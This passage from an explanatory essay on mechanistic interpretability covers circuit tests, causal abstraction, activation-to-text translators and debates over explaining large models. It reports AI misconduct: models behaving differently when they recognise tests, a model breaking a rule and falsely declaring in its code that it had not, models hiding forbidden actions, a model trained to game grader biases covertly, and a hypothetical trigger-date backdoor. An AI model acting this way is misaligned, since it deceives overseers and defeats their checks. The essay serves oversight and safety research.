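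Removing transistors one at a time is much like ablating neurons. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were essential to a single game because they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only that game needed. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

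Recording the transistors' activity was just as misleading, because some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though none of the examples had a direct role in setting it. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors did better, and found signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct, but they were far from explaining how the chip fetches an instruction and carries it out.

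Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of loading a game, which involves many operations at once. Researchers who study circuits in language models partly avoid this problem by using prompts that differ in one respect, such as which name appears twice.

### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues judged their name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A circuit is faithful if it does the task as the whole network does when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In *MIB* (2025), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues measure this as

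faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m is the margin between the right answer and an alternative, and "nothing" is the network with all its parts ablated. A score of 100% means that the circuit produces the same margin as the network.

The score depends on what replaces the ablated parts. Suppose the ten-weight network receives 3 and then 1, and someone proposes that the final value of neuron B is the whole circuit for the last step. The network's margin is 4.

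| Replacement values | Margin with only B kept | Margin with nothing kept | Faithfulness of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Averages over many inputs | 2.9 | 0 | 72% |
| Values from the run with 1 and 3 | 0 | −4 | 50% |

All of these scores are correct. Zeroing neuron A changes nothing because A is already zero in this run. Between this run and the one with the numbers swapped, A and B change by the same amount, and each accounts for half the change in the margin.

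*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the scores of Wang and colleagues' circuit also depended on how it was tested. Copying values from other prompts gave lower scores than using averages, and ablating whole parts gave different scores from ablating only the connections between them. Some choices gave scores below 0% or above 100%. A circuit can score above 100% if it leaves out parts that make the right answer less likely, as the six-piece explanation of "The princess lost her" did.

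Completeness requires that the circuit and the network still behave alike after researchers remove the same parts from both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows with an example why faithfulness isn't enough. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, because it always gives the same output as the network. But if we remove A from both the circuit and the network, the circuit always outputs 0 while the network still works through B. So a circuit with only A is incomplete, and so is one with only B.

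Minimality requires every part of the circuit to be needed. Testing this by removing one part at a time would rule out the correct circuit, which still works if either A or B is removed alone. Wang and colleagues therefore count a part as needed if removing it matters after some other parts have been removed. B passes because it matters once A is gone. Their own circuit failed a hard version of the completeness test, which searched for removals that would make the circuit and the model disagree. Adversarial removal applies a similar idea to pieces of weights.

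### Swapping an intermediate value

A circuit is the part of a network where a computation happens. Researchers can test a claim about what the computation is by expressing the claim as an algorithm, making corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network, and comparing the effects. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding changes always have corresponding effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use this idea to describe many methods in the same terms, including path patching and sparse autoencoders.

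The algorithm proposed for the ten-weight network stores the first number and then compares it with the second. For the inputs 3 and −1, the right answer is that the second is smaller. If we replace the stored 3 with the −2 stored in another run, the algorithm compares −2 with −1 and outputs that the first is smaller.

To make the same change in the network, we have to specify where the number is stored. If it is stored as the difference A − B, we copy both neurons from the other run, so that A is 0 and B is 2. After reading −1, the network has A = 1 and B = 0 and answers that the first number is smaller, as predicted. If neuron A alone stored the number, copying only A would give the same answer. Instead, both neurons are 0 after the copy, and reading −1 gives A = 0 and B = 1, so the network still answers that the second number is smaller. This one swap shows that A alone does not store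 the number, although A does hold the first number whenever it is positive.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. Mueller and colleagues used it to test whether language models add by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. Replacing the carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer to 32. To look for the carry, they used distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in the activations that best match a proposed variable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the swaps agreed with the algorithm 65% of the time at the best layer. Agreement reached 84% at the best layer when the variable was the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The lower score for addition means that either carrying is a poor description of how this model adds, or the search didn't find the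 carry.

### When many explanations fit

A proposed algorithm can match the result of every swap even when other algorithms match them equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for each input being 1 while the other is 0.

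The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit by itself, and they found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, consistent with its activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit. They also tried the reverse, starting with just two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

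Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by searching for circuits first rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

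These counts probably overstate the problem for language models, because XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Many of the circuits must also overlap, and running a circuit by itself tests only its faithfulness. But nobody can search a large network exhaustively, so researchers who find one good circuit there usually don't know how many others would have passed the same test.

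False explanations are harder to detect if researchers can translate between algorithm and network however they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it. The proof's main assumptions are that every input produces different activations at each layer and that each layer can lead to every output. A complicated enough translation can then identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and choose new activations that make the network give that answer. The match then depends on computation done by the translation, which the explanation wrongly attributes to the network.

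Sutter and colleagues showed that such translations can be learned in practice. Their task was to choose between two names, and their algorithm notes the order of the names and then picks one. With a nonlinear translation, the algorithm agreed with randomly initialised Pythia models on 100% of swaps, even though those models can't do the task.

### Ruling explanations out

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear translations, which assumes that features are directions. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the linear match was poor at first and improved roughly in step with the model's performance, as a measure of what the network has learned should. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction intuitively persuasive but can't formally justify it, and it would miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly. The linear match was also sometimes better than the model's accuracy,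 so even a linear translation may have been learning part of the task itself.

Predictions on new inputs are a stronger test. The nonlinear translations worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when none of the names had appeared in training. A translation that had found how the model itself records name order should work with any names. In a similar test, OpenAI correctly predicted that models would miscount brackets in long lists.

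Testing more kinds of intervention can distinguish explanations that fit ordinary inputs equally well. In the example with two copies of X, setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the network output 1, whereas someone who thought only B mattered would predict 0. If explanations must match the network exactly, more tests can rule out explanations but never add any. Preferring simpler explanations helps less, because A alone and B alone are equally simple and both are wrong. If several explanations survive, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. Méloux and colleagues add that a person who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions.

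Editing the network can also test an explanation, if the explanation predicts a specific result. Jonas and Kording describe a demanding standard, understanding a part well enough to replace it with one built from the description. ARC came close when it hand-built a more accurate version of its 32-weight network. An edit that merely changes the network's answer is much weaker evidence, because edits to randomly chosen attention heads often change it just as well.

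Benchmarks let researchers compare methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures how far the circuits' faithfulness is from 100%, averaged over sizes from 0.1% of a model's connections upwards, so a perfect score is zero. On a task where GPT-2 small has to choose the right name, random circuits score about 0.75. A gradient-based form of patching scored 0.29 on this task when it used average activations and 0.03 when it used activations from contrasting prompts. Some of that difference arises because the benchmark also uses contrasting prompts to score the circuits.

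A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods locate a variable, such as the carry. Distributed alignment search did best, though it was trained using the proposed algorithm. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain coordinates of the activations.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. For choosing names in GPT-2 small, the best new circuit methods lowered the score from 0.03 to 0.02, matching an exact but much slower method. One of them discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples of the data. It was among the best on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.45, worse than an older method's 0.09.

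These scores measure how well a circuit imitates a model, not whether it is the right circuit. To check that, Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to choose names using a circuit they had specified in advance. They measured how often each method ranked a connection from that circuit above one from outside it. The best method scored 0.81, where guessing would score about 0.5. Exact patching of every connection, which had tied for the best score on GPT-2 small, scored only 0.28, possibly because it was slow and so used fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it misses their combined effects.

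## Can the largest models be explained step by step?

Nobody has explained a large language model step by step, and researchers disagree about whether to keep trying. Some think a complete explanation is possible but too far off to help with the models companies are releasing now. Others doubt that a complete explanation could take a form people can use, or think people can often manage without one.

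### Two teams change course

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that people would understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) gives several reasons, including the rapid progress of AI and the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders.

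The team had spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a few features. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how good it had to be or what a given error meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built from interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but found that they mostly did no better.

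The team now picks problems on which it can measure success. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose safety tests found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Because the activations were altered, this figure only estimates how the real model would act if it didn't recognise a test. Still, the researchers corrected a badly misleading result without having to explain the whole model.

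Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't rule out reaching a complete explanation with more time, and they don't want everyone else to stop trying. One commenter on their post objected that important discoveries rarely start with a plan for using them, and asked readers to imagine Darwin considering only ideas that would be useful within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, warns that methods that use a model's internals require extra resources but have to compete with simpler methods that don't use them, so only research that wins the comparison will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand more. That could happen, but the DeepMind team had already tried the alternative and had spent months improving a metric without learning much.

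Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to break models down completely into interpretable parts, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know what was happening inside them at the time.

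Some people are still interested in the older goal. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* cites the circuits and geometric patterns researchers have already found, though Goodfire's business depends on there being more to find. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons when the two companies discussed an acquisition or partnership.

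### How much is left

Jacob Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, but whether that figure is reasonable depends on what counts as understanding. 0.01% of Kimi K3's weights is 280 million weights, while the largest trained network that ARC "more-or-less" understands by its own standard has 32 weights. The estimate is generous by that standard, and it looks too low only if labelling a neuron counts as understanding it.

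Even with perfect labels, it would be hard to tell which features affect each other. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with one description that holds in every context. Someone with a perfect list of features could estimate how strongly one affects another by taking the direction the first writes to the residual stream and measuring how far it points along the direction the second reads. But in superposition, as in the pentagon network, unrelated features overlap, so many of them will seem to be connected.

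In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections join features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Someone reading the connections like lines of code would find many that do nothing and some that make the model slightly worse. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps.

A correct account would also be very long. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a model whose weights fill terabytes is unlikely to have an explanation that fits in a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. That seems right, but a useful explanation could be much longer than a paragraph. If one word could account for a thousand weights, an explanation of Kimi K3 would have 2.8 billion words. Reading it at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 64 years.

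Nobody would read all of that, just as nobody reads all the code in a large operating system. Programmers look up the part they need. For this to work with a network, the answer to each question has to depend on a few parts that people can find. Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model isn't an encouraging example, because the more faithful account of why it wrote "her" after "The princess lost" still needed 150 pieces.

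### Explanations for algorithms

ARC proposes that algorithms should use the explanation, so that no person has to read it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers might never see the harmful output, however many times they run the model. An algorithm with a good enough explanation of the model could calculate the probability of that output without coming across it, and developers could then train the model to lower that probability.

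People would still have to trust the algorithm, but they could understand its general procedure without following everything it produced, much as Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing without checking every map by hand.

The procedure doesn't exist yet. Hilton's team tested several methods on transformers with one to four layers. Wu and Hilton reported in 2024 that methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output worked best, ahead of methods that extrapolated from ordinary activations. ARC has no good estimate of this kind even for its trained network of 432 weights.

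### Translating activations into text

A more modest aim is to describe in words what a single activation represents, where an activation is the whole list of numbers in the residual stream at one token. An earlier system for doing this, *LatentQA*, learned from questions and answers about activations, so its training required examples with known answers.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without answers. They start with three copies of a model. The first is the model they want to study. The second, the verbaliser, receives one of its activations in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs. The third, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average of this error small:

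‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The setup is like a sparse autoencoder, but it uses text instead of a list of feature strengths.

Suppose the activation comes from a rhyming couplet. If the text mentions only that the input is a poem, the reconstructor can do little better than produce an average activation for poems. If the text adds that the next line will probably end in "rabbit", and the activation contains that information, the reconstructor can get closer. Training therefore favours descriptions with details that are actually in the activation.

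The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions more likely if they led to good reconstructions.

The error doesn't measure whether the text is readable, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin by training both parts on another Claude model's summaries of the text before each activation, and they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. To look for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

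They measure success by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions account for. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4, and full training scored 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation unexplained.

### What the translations have found

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such conversation, the translations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, which had looked like the obvious cause. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is good evidence for the method because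 the translations led to a prediction that people could check outside the model.

In another test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's answer. The translations suggested it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the question.

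Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited translations to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. For a couplet that was going to end in "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited translations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

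The most important use so far is to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Opus 4.6 suspected this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, though it never wrote that it was suspicious. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations with users.

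To get these percentages, the researchers translated 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any translation mentioned testing. Translating more tokens could only have raised the percentages, so they don't measure how often the model believed it was in a test. On a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the translations showed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. For example, when the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, signs of suspicion became less common or stayed the same in every test.

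### Invented details

The translations often contain false statements. For the rabbit couplet, one quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a source that the passage didn't mention.

People can catch these mistakes by looking at the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to learn which statements to trust. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details. Statements that also appeared in the translations of neighbouring tokens were also right more often. Deleting a true statement usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

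All these checks test statements about the prompt. If a translation says that the model is planning to deceive someone, there is no text to check that against. The verbaliser is also a large network that nobody can explain, and it could infer things from an activation that the original model never inferred. Its early training may encourage this, because it starts by imitating summaries written under instructions to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. Those summaries are plausible guesses about thoughts, and the researchers admit that the wording of the instructions was leading.

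The method also takes a lot of compute. Each translation is about 500 tokens long, so translating every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A model may also be unable to describe some of the information it contains, such as a hidden trigger that other methods could detect.

Lindsey reports that such translators are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. This is a sensible way to use them, because a false alarm takes up some of an investigator's time, while relying on an incomplete translation could mean missing the behaviour altogether.

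Even a perfect translation of an activation would describe only what the activation contains. A step-by-step explanation would also have to show how the model computed it and what later layers do with it.

### A model's own account

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model reads it as it continues, but it may not describe the computation that produced it. For example, Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but it had computed the sum differently. Opus 4.6 sometimes reached the right answer repeatedly in its written working, such as 24, but kept giving a wrong one, such as 48.

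Written reasoning can also leave things out. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. The model never mentioned a grader in its writing, but the translations described the line as a way to mislead one.

Asking the model afterwards isn't a complete solution. Anthropic published evidence in October 2025 that language models can introspect on their internal states, and models can sometimes name a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. But a model that answers a question about an earlier response can reread the whole conversation and draw new conclusions from it, and it might not answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the verbaliser is less likely to draw new conclusions because it sees only one activation,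 though they call this speculation. They also think it is less likely to be dishonest because training rewards it for describing that activation fully, but the details it invents are a reason for caution about this.

### AI agents as investigators

If explaining a model is too much work for people, AI agents could do it. Language models already write most feature labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system that automatically labels features and scores the labels, because no team could go through millions of features by hand. The agents that studied neurons for Tigges and colleagues also ran their own experiments.

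Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the harder job of finding a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the automatic graders that developers use in training. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question the model and examine its internals. To succeed, the agent had to find out that the model knew it was exploiting known biases.

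Without access to the training data, agents with the translator won 12 to 15% of the time, and agents with other tools won less than 3% of the time. The translator didn't help agents find many more of the odd behaviours, though. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the invented study almost at once, and the translator didn't improve their results.

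Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. Two of the researchers first graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs. They had also changed an older set of instructions to give credit for evidence from inside the model, the kind the translator provides. The change is reasonable, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

The researchers could grade these reports because they had planted the motive. Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary model beforehand, so an agent's explanation would have to pass the same tests as a person's, such as predicting what the model does on new inputs. Agents can run far more of these tests than people can, but they can also try far more explanations, which makes it more likely that one will fit by chance, as with the dead salmon.

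### Doing without an explanation

Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should use models that are legible from the start. She pointed out that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, we could use the explanation instead of the model. If it doesn't match perfectly, it is wrong in some cases, and people may not know which. The ten-weight network fits the first half of this argument, since anyone who knows that it subtracts can do the subtraction without the network.

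Rudin also argued that legible models don't have to be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful variables such as age and income. One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as the secret program that courts use. More generally, Rudin reasoned that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

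In 2018, DeVries and colleagues trained a network with more than 13,000 weights to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur. A year later, Mignan and Broccardo matched its accuracy with a formula that had two adjustable numbers.

The argument is weaker for images and text, where a single pixel or letter means little. Rudin and colleagues built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, so a bird's head might count as evidence because it resembles one in a training picture. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make such a classifier match patches that look nothing alike. For language, the closest equivalent is OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which need far more computation than ordinary models.

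Duede defends opaque models by arguing that scientists can use them to find ideas and then justify the ideas in some other way. In one of his examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict a property of a knot called its signature from measurements of the knot's geometry. Gradient attributions suggested that only a few of the measurements mattered. The mathematicians used this to guess a formula, found counterexamples to their first version, and proved a corrected one. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds whether or not the attributions were right.

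The same applies when a network writes the proof itself. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but they don't need to know how the network produced the steps.

This works only where an independent check exists. A lender that turns down an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan, so it can't use the result to justify the decision and has to justify how it made it. Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model is hard to improve on in such cases.
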